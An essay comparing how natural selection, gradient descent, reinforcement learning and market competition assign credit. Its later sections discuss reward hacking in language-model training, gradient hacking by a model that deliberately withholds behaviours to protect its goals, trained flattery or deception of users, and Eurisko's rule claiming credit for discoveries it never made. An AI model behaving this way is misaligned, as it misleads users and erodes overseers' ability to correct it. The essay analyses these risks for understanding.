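Writers on AI often use bits to measure how much information a process loses when it assigns credit coarsely. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates natural selection in human ancestors at "a handful" of bits per generation. Gradient descent, by contrast, computes a derivative for each of billions or trillions of parameters on every batch of text.

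The low figure for selection comes from counting deaths. If a pair of animals has 16 young and 2 survive, selection has kept one in eight, which is 3 bits. In 1995 Robert Worden derived a limit of this kind, under which a species with $N$ offspring per pair gains less than about $\log_2(N/2)$ bits per generation over the long run. Worden counts the information that appears in an animal's body and behaviour, so a species that goes from half blue and half brown eyes to all blue gains one bit. At one bit per generation, two million years of human evolution, or about 100,000 generations of 20 years, would have added 12.5 kilobytes.

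In 2007 Yudkowsky extended the argument in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. Copying errors affect about one DNA base in 100 million per generation, and Yudkowsky assumed that removing each harmful error requires one death. With one bit of selection per generation, mammals could then maintain at most 100 million meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes. A simulation Yudkowsky wrote to check this contradicted the calculation. Yudkowsky explains in *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* that one death can remove many harmful mutations, because the animals with the most of them are the most likely to die. Under the simulation's assumptions, the entire human genome could be meaningful.

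David MacKay showed in 1999 that sexual reproduction can make a population gain fitness much faster. In MacKay's model, a genome is a string of $G$ bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation and the fitter half survives. With 10,000 bits, random genomes have 5,000 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and keeping the top half raises the average by about 40. In an asexual population, the survivors soon become near-copies of one another, and mutation then supplies a gain of up to roughly one bit per generation. In a sexual population, recombination keeps producing new mixtures, so the spread of fitness stays wide and the gain stays on the order of $\sqrt{G}$ bits per generation. For a genome of 100 million bits, that is on the order of 10,000 bits per generation.

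Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, replies that no living thing has genes whose effects simply add up. Enzymes work in chains that fail if one link fails, and an eye needs many parts that fit together. The objection is good for parts that are useless alone, but weaker for effects that multiply, which Worden also mentions, because choosing the top half depends only on how the animals rank. If each good bit multiplies fitness by the same amount, the ranking is the same as in MacKay's model.

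Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, bring these results under one bound. They measure information by how far selection shifts the outcome from what mutation and chance alone would produce. The gain per generation cannot exceed

$$k N C, \quad \text{where } C = \sum q_i w_i \log_2 w_i$$

Here $N$ is the size of the population, $k$ is 1 for asexual and 2 for sexual reproduction, and $C$ measures how much fitness varies. The earlier wolves, half with a fitness of 1.2 and half with 0.8, have a $C$ of about 0.03. In a sexual population of 10,000, that allows up to 600 bits per generation.

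The older limits amount to $C$ without the factor $N$. Hledík and colleagues show that these limits hold when selection is very strong. For example, if only the carriers of one gene can breed, that gene takes over in a single generation, and all the births reflect the same choice. The larger figure requires weak selection on each of many genes. At 600 bits per generation, selection could in theory specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations, though Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that this happened. "A handful of bits" may therefore be a fair guess at what human ancestors gained, but it is not a mathematical limit.

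The comparison can also overstate what gradient descent learns. A billion derivatives computed from the same batch of text are not independent, and together they cannot add more information than the batch contains. If a model predicts text well enough that each new token adds 2 bits on average, a batch of a million tokens contains about 2 million bits that the model could learn from. This is still thousands of times more than 600, but the advantage comes from the amount of data as well as from backpropagation. With the same data, a method that gave the whole model a single score, as evolution strategies do for each variant, would discard most of that information.

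### One reward for many actions

Reinforcement learning assigns credit precisely to parameters but only coarsely to actions. Suppose a model writes a thousand-token solution to a maths problem, and a checker marks it right. The simplest methods then make all thousand tokens more likely, including those in a pointless detour. Backpropagation computes how each parameter affected the probability of each token, but it cannot determine which tokens led to the right answer, because a pass-or-fail mark contains at most one bit of information, however long the solution.

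As in evolution, averaging over many attempts helps separate what contributes to success from what merely accompanies it. Suppose the model tries a problem 100 times and gets it right 60 times. A common method compares each attempt with the average, so a right answer gets a credit of +0.4 and a wrong one −0.6. In half of the attempts the model checks its arithmetic, and 40 of those 50 are right. The total credit for checking is $40 \times 0.4 - 10 \times 0.6 = 10$, so the model will do it more often. A cheerful opening phrase that has no effect on the answer also appears in 50 attempts, and 30 of those are right. Its total credit is $30 \times 0.4 - 20 \times 0.6 = 0$.

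If the phrase appears in exactly the attempts where the model checks its work, it is also credited with 10 and becomes more common. This is the equivalent of genetic hitchhiking. Randomness in how the model picks its tokens can separate the two, as recombination separates genes, because it produces some attempts with the check but not the phrase and others with the phrase but not the check.

Engineers can assign credit more precisely by training a second network to predict, partway through an attempt, how likely the attempt is to succeed. If one step raises the prediction from 40% to 70%, that step gets credit for the difference.

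### Algorithms that assign credit by trade

Some learning algorithms get a similar result from buying and selling. John Holland's bucket brigade, from the 1980s, governs a collection of if-then rules, each with a stock of money called its strength. Rules that fit the current situation bid for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the rule that acted just before it, and the rule acting when a reward arrives keeps the reward.

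Suppose rule A opens a door, rule B crosses the room, and rule C picks up a prize worth 100. Each rule starts with 50 and bids a tenth of what it has.

| | A has | B has | C has |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After run 1 | 50 | 50 | 145 |
| After run 2 | 50 | 59.50 | 230.50 |
| After run 3 | 50.95 | 76.60 | 307.45 |

In the first run, only C, the last rule in the chain, profits. C can then bid more in the second run, and B receives that higher bid. B can then bid more in the third run, and A receives it. Credit therefore moves back one rule per run, whereas backpropagation assigns credit along the whole chain in one pass. But the bucket brigade needs no derivatives, so it works with rules that are either on or off, and no rule needs information about the rest of the chain.

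Eric Baum's Hayek machine, from the 1990s, makes the property rights stricter. Its agents are small programs that bid for control of the whole task. The winner pays the previous owner, acts, keeps any reward, and sells control to the next bidder. An agent that pays 40, earns no reward, and leaves the task in a state worth only 30 to the next bidder loses 10. Agents that run out of money disappear, and rich ones produce mutated offspring. Baum required that the task always have one owner and that trades never create money, because otherwise an agent could grow rich without contributing anything. It learned to solve block-stacking puzzles. The machine uses prices to assign credit among agents, but selection still acts on each agent as a whole.

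Recent work on "price recursion" connects these auctions to Wentworth's supply chain. It models an economy as a network of factories. The price of a good is what the good is worth to consumers directly, plus the value of what the next factory can make from it. Computing prices this way is the backward pass of backpropagation. The formula also has the form of the Bellman equation in reinforcement learning, which values a situation by the reward it brings now plus the value of the situation that follows. When the factories form a single line, the match is exact, and each factory corresponds to one layer of a neural network. If each factory adjusts its settings to raise its own profit at current prices, together they take the same step as gradient descent.

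The match is harder to make when a good has several uses. A network can send the same number to two places, and backpropagation adds the derivatives from both, but a unit of steel that goes into a car cannot also go into a ship. The price-recursion model therefore tracks the share of a good that goes to each buyer, and shifts more of the good toward the buyers who gain most until an extra unit is worth the same to all of them. However, the model assumes that shares move this way and does not derive it from firms that have limited budgets and pursue their own profit, so it is better evidence that a market could be designed to train like a network than that existing markets do.

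### Which predictions depend on fine credit

Predictions about harmful traits depend heavily on how finely a process assigns credit. In a genome, a harmful variant can persist because it sits next to a useful one. In a network, each parameter has its own derivative, so gradient descent pushes against a setting that raises the training loss, however well the other parameters are doing. Pretraining therefore mostly lacks the mechanism that preserves harmful variants in genomes, and the many harmful accidents in genomes are a weak reason to expect as many in trained networks. The expectation is more reasonable for habits that a model picks up in reinforcement learning, where one reward covers many actions.

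Useless traits can persist under either kind of credit, since gradient descent has no slope to follow when a trait doesn't affect the loss. A behaviour that never affects the loss in training but does damage later can persist for the same reason, and more precise credit would not help.

Gradient descent assigns exact credit to each parameter, but not to each trait. Suppose that raising one parameter makes a chatbot more accurate, which adds 3 to its score, and more flattering, which subtracts 2. The net effect is +1, so training raises the parameter and the chatbot flatters more. Gradient descent can reduce the flattery by adjusting other parameters in the same step, if the network has some way to change one trait without the other. Selection can't do this until a suitable mutation appears.

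The time evolution took to produce intelligence is also a poor guide to how long training must take, because the two processes extract such different amounts of information from each trial. However, coarse credit lets selection act on any change that a mutation produces, including a new body plan, while ordinary training adjusts parameters within a design that engineers have already fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that, for this reason, selection may sometimes find deeper tricks.

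Yudkowsky and Soares offer a "wild guess" that the language models of 2024 were vast collections of fairly shallow patterns, because gradient descent can store so many patterns and each token allows only limited computation. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, which they count as about 500 sequential steps per token. But models that write out their reasoning can take many more steps, and by August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares found the newer models less shallow. So gradient descent's fine-grained credit assignment does not by itself limit a network to shallow thinking.

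Training can assign credit to particular parts of a model, but competition between AI companies rewards the model as a whole. If customers choose a model because it writes the best code, its maker gains market share, and any tendency the model has to flatter or deceive users spreads too. The company's profit doesn't distinguish between the two traits, even where further training could separate them.

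## Many competing variants or one changing model

A population of 10,000 mice contains thousands of different genomes, and natural selection acts on all of them at once. Ordinary training has one model, and each new version overwrites the last. Having a population gives natural selection several abilities that ordinary training lacks, but it also allows conflicts that a single model largely avoids.

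### What a population holds in reserve

Suppose lava darkens the ground where the mice live, and 1% of them already have dark fur. If dark mice leave 10% more young than pale ones, and young always match their parents, dark mice become the majority in about 48 generations. If no mouse had dark fur, the population would have to wait for a mutation. With one copying error per 100 million copies of a DNA base, an error at one particular base would turn up about once in 5,000 generations, and chance would usually eliminate it soon after. Biologists call existing differences like those in fur color standing variation. A network has none, because it has only one value for each parameter, but it also needs it less, because gradient descent computes which way to move every parameter as soon as the task changes.

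Populations can also pass through forms that are worse than the ones they started with. Suppose two mutations each lower fitness by 1% alone but raise it together. In an asexual population of 100, a single new copy of one of them has about a 1 in 320 chance of taking over by luck (genetic drift). In a population of 1,000, the chance is about 1 in 24 billion. But a large population can still acquire both mutations without the first one taking over. Each new copy of the first mutation leaves an average of about 100 carriers, counted over all generations, before its line dies out. Any of them may acquire the other mutation, while the rest of the population stays as fit as before.

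A single model has to get past the region of higher loss itself. The noise in SGD sometimes carries it through. A network with billions of parameters may also find a way around, since the loss may not rise in every direction.

Evolution can keep several incompatible solutions at once because populations can split. If a river divides a population of mice, each side accumulates mutations that work well with the other genes on that side but may work badly with genes from across the river. Once hybrids are sterile or too sickly to survive, the two sides are separate species.

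Networks can be incompatible in much the same way. If two networks start from different random parameters and learn the same task, averaging their parameters usually produces a network that performs badly. But ordinary training works on only one solution at a time, so engineers who want several have to train several models.

### When success depends on the others

In a population, a trait's value can depend on how common it is. The standard example is the hawk–dove game, in which two animals compete for food worth 2 units of fitness. Two hawks fight until one is injured, which lowers its fitness by 4. Doves share the food with other doves and give way to hawks.

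| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk gets | (2 − 4)/2 = −1 on average | 2 |
| A dove gets | 0 | 1 |

If hawks make up a share $p$ of the population, a hawk gets $2 - 3p$ on average and a dove gets $1 - p$. At 10% hawks, hawks get 1.7 and doves get 0.9, so hawks become more common. At 90% hawks, hawks get −0.7 and doves get 0.1, so hawks become rarer. The two payoffs are equal at $p = \tfrac12$, and the population settles there with both types present. The average payoff is then 0.5, half what a population of only doves would get.

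Under a fixed loss, by contrast, a good setting doesn't become a bad one by becoming common. A language model's loss on a sentence depends on its predictions and the tokens that actually came next, and it would be the same if a million other models had made the same predictions.

Self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, brings the effect back. Suppose a model plays hawk with probability $x$ against a copy that plays hawk with probability $q$. Its expected payoff is

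$$x(2 - 3q) + (1 - x)(1 - q)$$

which has a slope of $1 - 2q$ in $x$. If the model and its copy both start at 0.1, the slope is +0.8, so gradient ascent makes the model more hawkish. The engineers then update the copy to match, and the process repeats until both reach 0.5. Every small step improves the model's score against its current opponent, yet the average payoff between copies falls from 0.98 to 0.5. One model has reached the same balance as the population, by mixing the two behaviours.

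In some games, self-play can cycle through the same strategies. A model that learns to beat rock with paper next learns to beat paper with scissors, and then needs rock again. One remedy is to keep a population of models. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, against a league of current and past versions. Rival AI products also affect one another's success, even if their developers trained each one on a fixed loss.

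### Genes that cheat

Competition also occurs inside the genome. An animal with two different versions of a gene normally passes each to half of its young, but some versions reach more than half. The t haplotype, a group of genes in mice, disables sperm that lack it, so most of a male carrier's young inherit it. Biologists call this meiotic drive, after meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm.

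A gene that does this can spread while harming its carriers. Suppose carriers of a driving gene have 20% fewer young, but an animal with one copy passes it to 90% of them. For every one offspring of an ordinary animal, this carrier has an average of 0.8, and 0.72 inherit the gene. An ordinary animal passes each copy of the ordinary version to an average of only 0.5 offspring. The driving gene therefore becomes 44% more common each generation while it is rare. If two copies do no more harm than one, it eventually replaces the ordinary version. Every animal then has 20% fewer young than before, and the driving gene no longer has an advantage because no other version remains.

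Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, can also gain at the organism's expense. Many plants inherit them only through the egg. A mitochondrial mutation that stops a plant from making pollen can therefore spread if the plant makes more seeds as a result.

When a driving gene spreads, most other genes leave fewer copies because the animals carrying them have fewer young. A mutation elsewhere in the genome that silences the driving gene can therefore spread too. Recombination also limits drive, because it separates a driving gene from the genes that help it. The t haplotype largely avoids this because part of its chromosome is inverted, which blocks recombination. A gene that does recombine is combined with different genes in every generation, so it spreads most reliably by helping to build a healthy animal.

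### Could part of a network cheat?

AI safety researchers call it "gradient hacking" when a model influences its own training to control how training changes it. Meiotic drive looks similar, since in both cases something succeeds by manipulating the optimizer instead of by doing well on the selection target. The comparison works differently for part of a network than for a whole model.

Meiotic drive requires rival versions of a gene, a way to bias which version gets copied, and copying as the measure of success. A network's parameters have none of these. Each training step carries every parameter forward exactly once, regardless of its effect, and no weight reproduces separately. Gradient descent also pushes against any part of the network that raises the loss, including one that gains at the network's expense.

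Training can still leave part of a network unchanged. A unit that outputs zero on every training input has a gradient of zero, so training doesn't alter it, but the unit also doesn't affect the output or spread through the network. A part can also become entrenched because other parts rely on it. Removing it would raise the loss, even if a network built differently would do better without it. An entrenched part is more like an awkward body plan that evolution can't undo than a gene that spreads at its carrier's expense.

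Something more like meiotic drive can happen when the parts of a system have their own scores or shares of the work. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, from the early 1980s, scored each of its rules of thumb by worth, and rules earned credit for discovering other rules. One rule got a very high score by listing itself as the discoverer of rules it hadn't found. Some current language models divide their work among modules called experts, and a router picks which experts handle each token. An expert that gets more tokens is trained more and improves, so the router picks it even more often. A few experts can end up with most of the work while the others learn little, which makes the whole network worse. Engineers counter this by adding a term to the loss that evens out the shares, or by adjusting the router directly.

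A whole model that understood its training and wanted to keep its goals would be a different case. The closest biological parallel may be cancer, in which a line of cells escapes the body's controls and evades the immune system. But cancer cells succeed by multiplying, while a model would have to protect its goals through its behaviour. It would have little opportunity to do this in pretraining, where it can't choose the text, but more in reinforcement learning, where it learns from answers it produces.

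A model's current behaviour influences how training changes it. Suppose one behaviour earns a reward of 1 and another earns 0.5, and the model chooses the better one with probability $p$. In the simplest case, the push toward the better behaviour is $0.5 \times p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$, the push is 0.125. At $p = 0.001$, it is about 0.0005, or 250 times weaker. Training can barely reinforce a behaviour that the model almost never tries, just as selection can't favour a trait that no animal has.

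Driving genes arise by blind mutation and need no understanding of meiosis, but a model that deliberately held back a behaviour would need to know how training works and care about how it changes the model. Meiotic drive is therefore good evidence that optimizers can have exploitable rules, but weak evidence about how likely a model is to exploit them. Gradient descent's lack of recombination is also little reason for concern, since backpropagation already computes a separate gradient for each parameter.

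### Same task, different optimizer

Researchers can test how much the optimizer matters by changing it and keeping the model and the task. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, did this with seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target such as 950 from numbers such as 100, 50, 6 and 3. (One answer is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.)

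The evolution strategy tried 30 copies of the model at each step, each with random noise added to every parameter. With the same number of puzzle attempts, it raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better of two versions of GRPO. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement learning methods that use backpropagation.

That lead did not last. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same evolution strategy with a different implementation of GRPO. GRPO won seven of their eight comparisons, which covered two models and four tasks. Both papers tested the same two models on Countdown:

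| Countdown accuracy | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The GRPO scores differ much more between the papers than the evolution strategy's scores do, so the evolution strategy's original lead was probably due in large part to a weak GRPO baseline.

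These experiments also test only part of what a population does. The 30 copies exist for one step, and the algorithm then merges their results into a single model. No variation persists from one step to the next, and there are no separate species. The experiments mainly compare backpropagation with blind trials that each produce a single score.

### Does a population prevent reward hacking?

Qiu and colleagues also found a difference in reward hacking, which is earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers, with a reward that depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. For "Name one primary color", "Red" earned the highest reward, but any other three characters would have earned the same.

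GRPO sometimes hacked the reward by producing short strings of nonsense symbols when it had no penalty, or only a weak one, for drifting from the original model's behaviour. Stronger penalties prevented this. The evolution strategy had no such penalty and did not hack the reward in any run, although it scored about as well as GRPO.

Their explanation is that an evolution strategy improves the average score of a group of nearby models. Suppose a hack scores 1 at one exact setting of the parameters but only 0.2 at nearby settings, while an honest solution scores 0.8 throughout its neighbourhood. The group's average score is then higher around the honest solution. For the same reason, selection favours genomes that tolerate mutation in populations with high mutation rates. But if a hack also works at nearby settings, averaging gives no protection against it.

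Qiu and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and their evidence comes from one reward function, one model and four runs per setting. Gradient-based training can also become more resistant to hacking without a population. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the main directions of the parameter updates changed much more in runs that hacked the reward than in clean runs. Restricting the updates to directions taken from clean training delayed the onset of hacking on maths problems. So the evolution strategy's resistance to hacking may depend less on having many variants than on which changes it tends to make.

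### What the two methods do to a model

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compares an evolution strategy with GRPO by using each to train a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in turn. The two methods reached similar accuracy on most tasks, but the evolution strategy moved the parameters 87 to 107 times farther, in a direction almost at right angles to GRPO's.

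Nearly all of the extra distance is drift. Most directions in parameter space barely affect the reward, so the random noise is never fully cancelled there and builds up. If the steps were entirely random, the expected squared distance would be

$$\frac{\alpha^2 T d}{N}$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $T$ the number of steps, $d$ the number of parameters and $N$ the number of copies. With $\alpha = 0.00075$, 100 steps, 4 billion parameters and 30 copies, the distance comes to about 87. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3 after the first task. After all four tasks, the formula gives 173, and they measured 173.0. The useful learning is such a small part of the movement that it hardly shows in the total.

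The two trained models can be combined despite the distance between them. When Hoy and colleagues blended the models' parameters in various proportions, the blends did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. In this respect, the models are more like two breeds than two species. Both came from the same pretrained model, and most of the difference between them has little effect on the tasks.

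But it can affect other abilities. On a test of general knowledge, the evolution strategy's model fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO's rose to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, the evolution strategy's model gained 2.2 points and GRPO's lost 1.3. Abdi and colleagues saw performance on a test of common sense drop by about 10%, and it kept dropping after the model had stopped improving at Countdown.

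Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute that moving the parameters far has to cause forgetting. Their evolution strategy moved the parameters 41 to 44 times farther than GRPO, yet it largely preserved the models' other abilities. They suggest that the model in the earlier experiment overfitted a small training set, which is plausible because both papers that reported forgetting used only 200 training examples per task. Ba and colleagues also found that performance on the trained task stayed about the same when they reset most of the smaller parameter changes to zero, so a minority of larger changes accounted for most of the improvement.

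Even so, the two methods made their largest changes in different parts of the two models that Ba and colleagues examined. The evolution strategy's largest changes were mostly in the parts that rescale signals inside the network or route information between tokens, while GRPO's were in the parts that read tokens in or write them out.

The behaviour differed too. Ba and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school maths problems and tested it on six tasks:

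| Average over six tasks | One attempt | At least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.1% | 78.6% |
| GRPO | 47.1% | 77.0% |
| Evolution strategy | 45.9% | 80.4% |

GRPO improved the first attempt more, but it seems to have concentrated on fewer ways of solving problems. The evolution strategy kept more available. Varied copies can help with this. If one copy solves a problem 90% of the time and another 10%, one attempt from each gives a 91% chance of at least one success, compared with 75% for two attempts by a model that succeeds half the time. The merged model keeps this advantage only under certain conditions, which Ba and colleagues state in a proof.

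### Same output, different internals

All of those models began with the same pretraining, so their internals had limited room to differ. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks with separate histories. The evolved ones came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and picked the ones they liked, and the site mutated the networks that had drawn them to make the next set.

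One of these networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues used SGD to train a network with the same layout, starting from random parameters, to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical, but the evolved network represents the skull's symmetry early on and uses it for both sides. Changing a single parameter can alter the width of the mouth or make the skull wink. The SGD network builds the picture from a disorderly patchwork, and changing its parameters distorts the skull in meaningless ways.

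Kumar and colleagues call the patchwork a "fractured entangled representation", because separate pieces do what one piece could do, such as drawing the left and right sides, and features that should vary independently can't. They suspect that large language models have the same problem. GPT-3, for instance, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. This error is consistent with fractured internals, but it could have other causes.

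The skull shows that two networks can give the same output for every input and still respond very differently to further change, so equal scores are weak evidence that two networks work the same way inside. We can learn much less from the experiment about evolution and SGD themselves, because more than the optimizer changed. The evolved network started small and grew, and its ancestors produced other images before a skull appeared. Visitors had no fixed goal, so someone breeding an egg could switch to a teapot if one appeared, whereas SGD had the finished skull as its target from the start.

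An earlier experiment, from 2011, suggests that the fixed target matters more than the optimizer. Woolley and Stanley set existing Picbreeder images as targets and had Picbreeder's own evolutionary algorithm reproduce them without visitors guiding it. The resulting networks were significantly more bloated than the originals.

Gradient descent can also produce tidier internals. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to compress and reconstruct another's internal activity, and rewarded the other network when its activity was easy to reconstruct. With this addition, a network trained to draw a Picbreeder butterfly developed visibly more regular internals. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, was trained with the same method on a form of modular arithmetic and generalised to unseen problems in about a twelfth of the usual number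 of training steps. They conclude that open-ended search may not be necessary for good internals.

A third comparison separates the effect of the optimizer from the effect of what it selects for. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) trained small networks to link items to their attributes, such as a canary to flying and singing. They trained some networks with SGD and others with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutated the best networks. Under both optimizers, the networks learned broad distinctions, such as plants against animals, before narrow ones, such as birds against fish.

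Midler and Vazquez then changed what the genetic algorithm rewarded. Each network trained briefly with SGD before receiving its score, but its offspring inherited the parameters it had before that training. Selection therefore favoured networks that learned well over networks that already performed well. After 4,000 generations the networks were still bad at the task, but they needed only 148 rounds of SGD to master it, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. They also distinguished the broad and narrow categories all at once. In this experiment, changing what selection favoured altered the networks' internals more than replacing SGD with a genetic algorithm did.

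The journal eLife, which published the paper with its reviews, calls the evidence incomplete. One reviewer asked for a control in which networks alternate between brief training and random noise, with no selection. Without that control, it is unclear how much of the faster learning comes from selection.

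## What is inherited, and for how long

Midler and Vazquez's genetic algorithm discarded what each network learned in its brief training, and animals reproduce in much the same way. A mouse that has learned its way through a maze has pups that know nothing about it. Gradient descent keeps what the network learns, and firms fall somewhere in between. These differences matter because a complicated design takes many small improvements, and each has to last long enough for later ones to build on it.

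### How losses limit what can build up

Biologists define heritability as the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. Suppose a breeder picks wolves whose legs are 4 cm longer than average, and the heritability of leg length is 0.5. Their pups' legs will be about 2 cm longer than average. The parents' other 2 cm came from things like good food, which pups don't inherit. If the breeder stops selecting, later generations will mostly keep the inherited 2 cm, because the genes behind it are copied intact.

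In the broader sense used here, heritability is how far anything from one generation reappears in the next, including a firm's habits or a network's parameters. Losses in this sense can recur. Suppose each generation adds an improvement $s$, and the next generation keeps a fraction $r$ of everything gained so far. The total gain $G$ then changes by

$$G_{n+1} = r(G_n + s)$$

It stops growing when $G = r(G + s)$, which gives a ceiling of $rs/(1-r)$. With $s = 1$, the gain builds up like this:

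| Fraction kept | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 9.5 | 63 | 99 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | None |

A process that loses half of its gains each time never gets further ahead than a single generation's improvement, however long it runs.

### Selection without evolution

DNA is inherited almost unchanged. At one copying error per 100 million bases, a gene of 1,000 bases has a 99.999% chance of reaching an offspring intact. Even without selection to remove damaged copies, half of the gene's copies would still be intact after about 69,000 generations.

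Yudkowsky argues in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that complex adaptations need this kind of fidelity and that companies don't have it. He starts from how slowly genes spread. A companion essay, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, gives the time for a useful gene to take over a population of $N$ as $2\ln(N)/s$ generations, where $s$ is now the gene's fitness advantage. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 100,000, that is 768 generations.

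The formula follows from the odds of carrying the gene. They start at about 1 to 100,000, and the gene has taken over when they reach about 100,000 to 1, so they have to grow by a factor of ten billion. The odds are multiplied by 1.03 each generation, so this takes roughly 768 generations. The gene also has to survive its first few generations, when chance can easily eliminate it. The probability that it survives is about $2s$, or 6%.

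A complex adaptation needs many such genes, and some of them are useful only once others are common. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that also have gene A. While 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05%, and a new copy of B has only a 0.1% chance of spreading. So A has to become common first and then stay common for hundreds of generations while B spreads.

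Companies compete, die and occasionally spin off new companies. But much of a company's character comes from a few senior people, and a spin-off can't copy them. Yudkowsky argues that if a company's descendants hardly resemble it after four generations, selection can accumulate over only about four generations. Even with perfect copying, companies would have had at most ten generations so far.

Yudkowsky compares companies to stars. Stars that burn out quickly are less likely to be seen, so the ones we see tend to be long-lived. But new stars don't copy the features that made old ones last, so nobody expects to find intricate mechanisms inside stars for burning longer. Likewise, bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, which makes the survivors more competent on average, but it can't explain a complicated production system. If one firm in eight survives, bankruptcy has supplied 3 bits of information,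 while the production system may take thousands of bits to describe, and the rest came from the people who designed it.

Selection also needs differences to act on, so high fidelity isn't enough. Yudkowsky's other example is a tiny machine that copies itself from instructions encrypted so that changing one bit scrambles the whole message. Such machines could copy themselves for thousands of generations and hardly evolve, since almost no variant would work well enough to have descendants.

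One reader of the essay objected that selection can have large effects without building anything complex. If one self-copying machine loses its off switch, its descendants could take over in a single round of selection. Low heritability is therefore a good reason to doubt that markets will evolve complex new designs by selection alone, but a weaker reason to doubt that they will spread a simple trait some firms already have.

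Another reader pointed out that firms copy one another's successful ideas without any company reproducing. *Evolutions Are Stupid* makes a similar point. A gene can spread only through its own replication, as if Henry Ford had to sell one car to buy the parts for 1.01 more, whereas a profitable business quickly attracts investors and imitators. If practices can spread between existing firms, company generations are the wrong thing to count.

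### Routines as the genes of firms

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed a different unit of inheritance in 1982. In their theory, firms carry routines, such as setting every price at cost plus 20%, and these play the role of genes. A supermarket chain with a good restocking routine can grow from ten branches to a hundred, spreading the routine without anyone founding a new company.

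In *The Concept of a Routine*, Hodgson (2004) describes a routine as a stored capacity to act, which persists when employees go home for the day. It rests on the habits of many employees, each responding to cues from the others, which helps explain how a routine can outlast the people who started it. But Hodgson notes that routines are much less durable than genes. Winter himself wrote in 1990 that the question of what firms inherit, and how, was "far from definitive resolution".

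An experiment with weaving firms in India gives a rough figure for how long management practices last. Researchers had changed the management of some randomly chosen firms, and Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues went back nine years later for *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020). The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the comparison group. Turnover among managers was one of the most common reasons for dropping a practice. If plants lose practices at a steady rate, losing half in nine years means keeping about 93% each year. A plant that added the same amount of improvement every year would then level off at 12 or 13 years' worth of improvements.

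Many of the practices spread to other plants in the same firm, but few spread to other firms. At least in this industry, then, practices may spread less through imitation between competitors than the second reader supposed.

Some effects last longer. In the 1950s a US programme sent Italian managers to train at American firms and gave other Italian companies modern machines. An unexpected budget cut excluded some firms that were due to take part, and these served as a comparison group. *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019) found that firms that had sent managers did better than the excluded firms for at least fifteen years. The firms with new machines also improved, but their gains levelled off.

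New firms can also inherit from existing ones when employees leave to start their own. IGC's *Employee Spinoffs and the Formation of Teams* describes evidence from Brazil that such spin-offs start larger than other new firms and are less likely to close. Spin-offs from exporters also tended to export to the same countries as their parents. This fits partial inheritance through what the founders know, but good firms may also hire people who go on to found good firms.

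### How strongly markets select

Market selection can build up lasting routines only if firms with better routines grow relative to their competitors. In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) tested this using data on 36,144 manufacturing firms, mostly from 2000 to 2007. They split each industry's productivity growth into the part that came from firms improving and the part that came from workers shifting toward more productive firms.

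Suppose two firms each employ half of an industry's workers. One produces 110 per worker and the other 90, so the average is 100. A year later, each firm produces 2 more per worker and the more productive firm employs 52% of the workers, so the average is 102.4. Improvement within the firms accounts for 2 of the 2.4 gain, and the shift of workers to the more productive firm accounts for the other 0.4, or about 17%.

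In the real data, the shift between firms was usually even less important. The percentages below are for the median industry in each country:

| | Firms | Productivity growth due to shifts between firms | Variation in sales growth that productivity explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 15,371 | 10% | 19% |
| Germany | 7,296 | −1% | 18% |
| UK | 10,428 | 6% | 14% |
| US | 3,049 | 9% | 15% |

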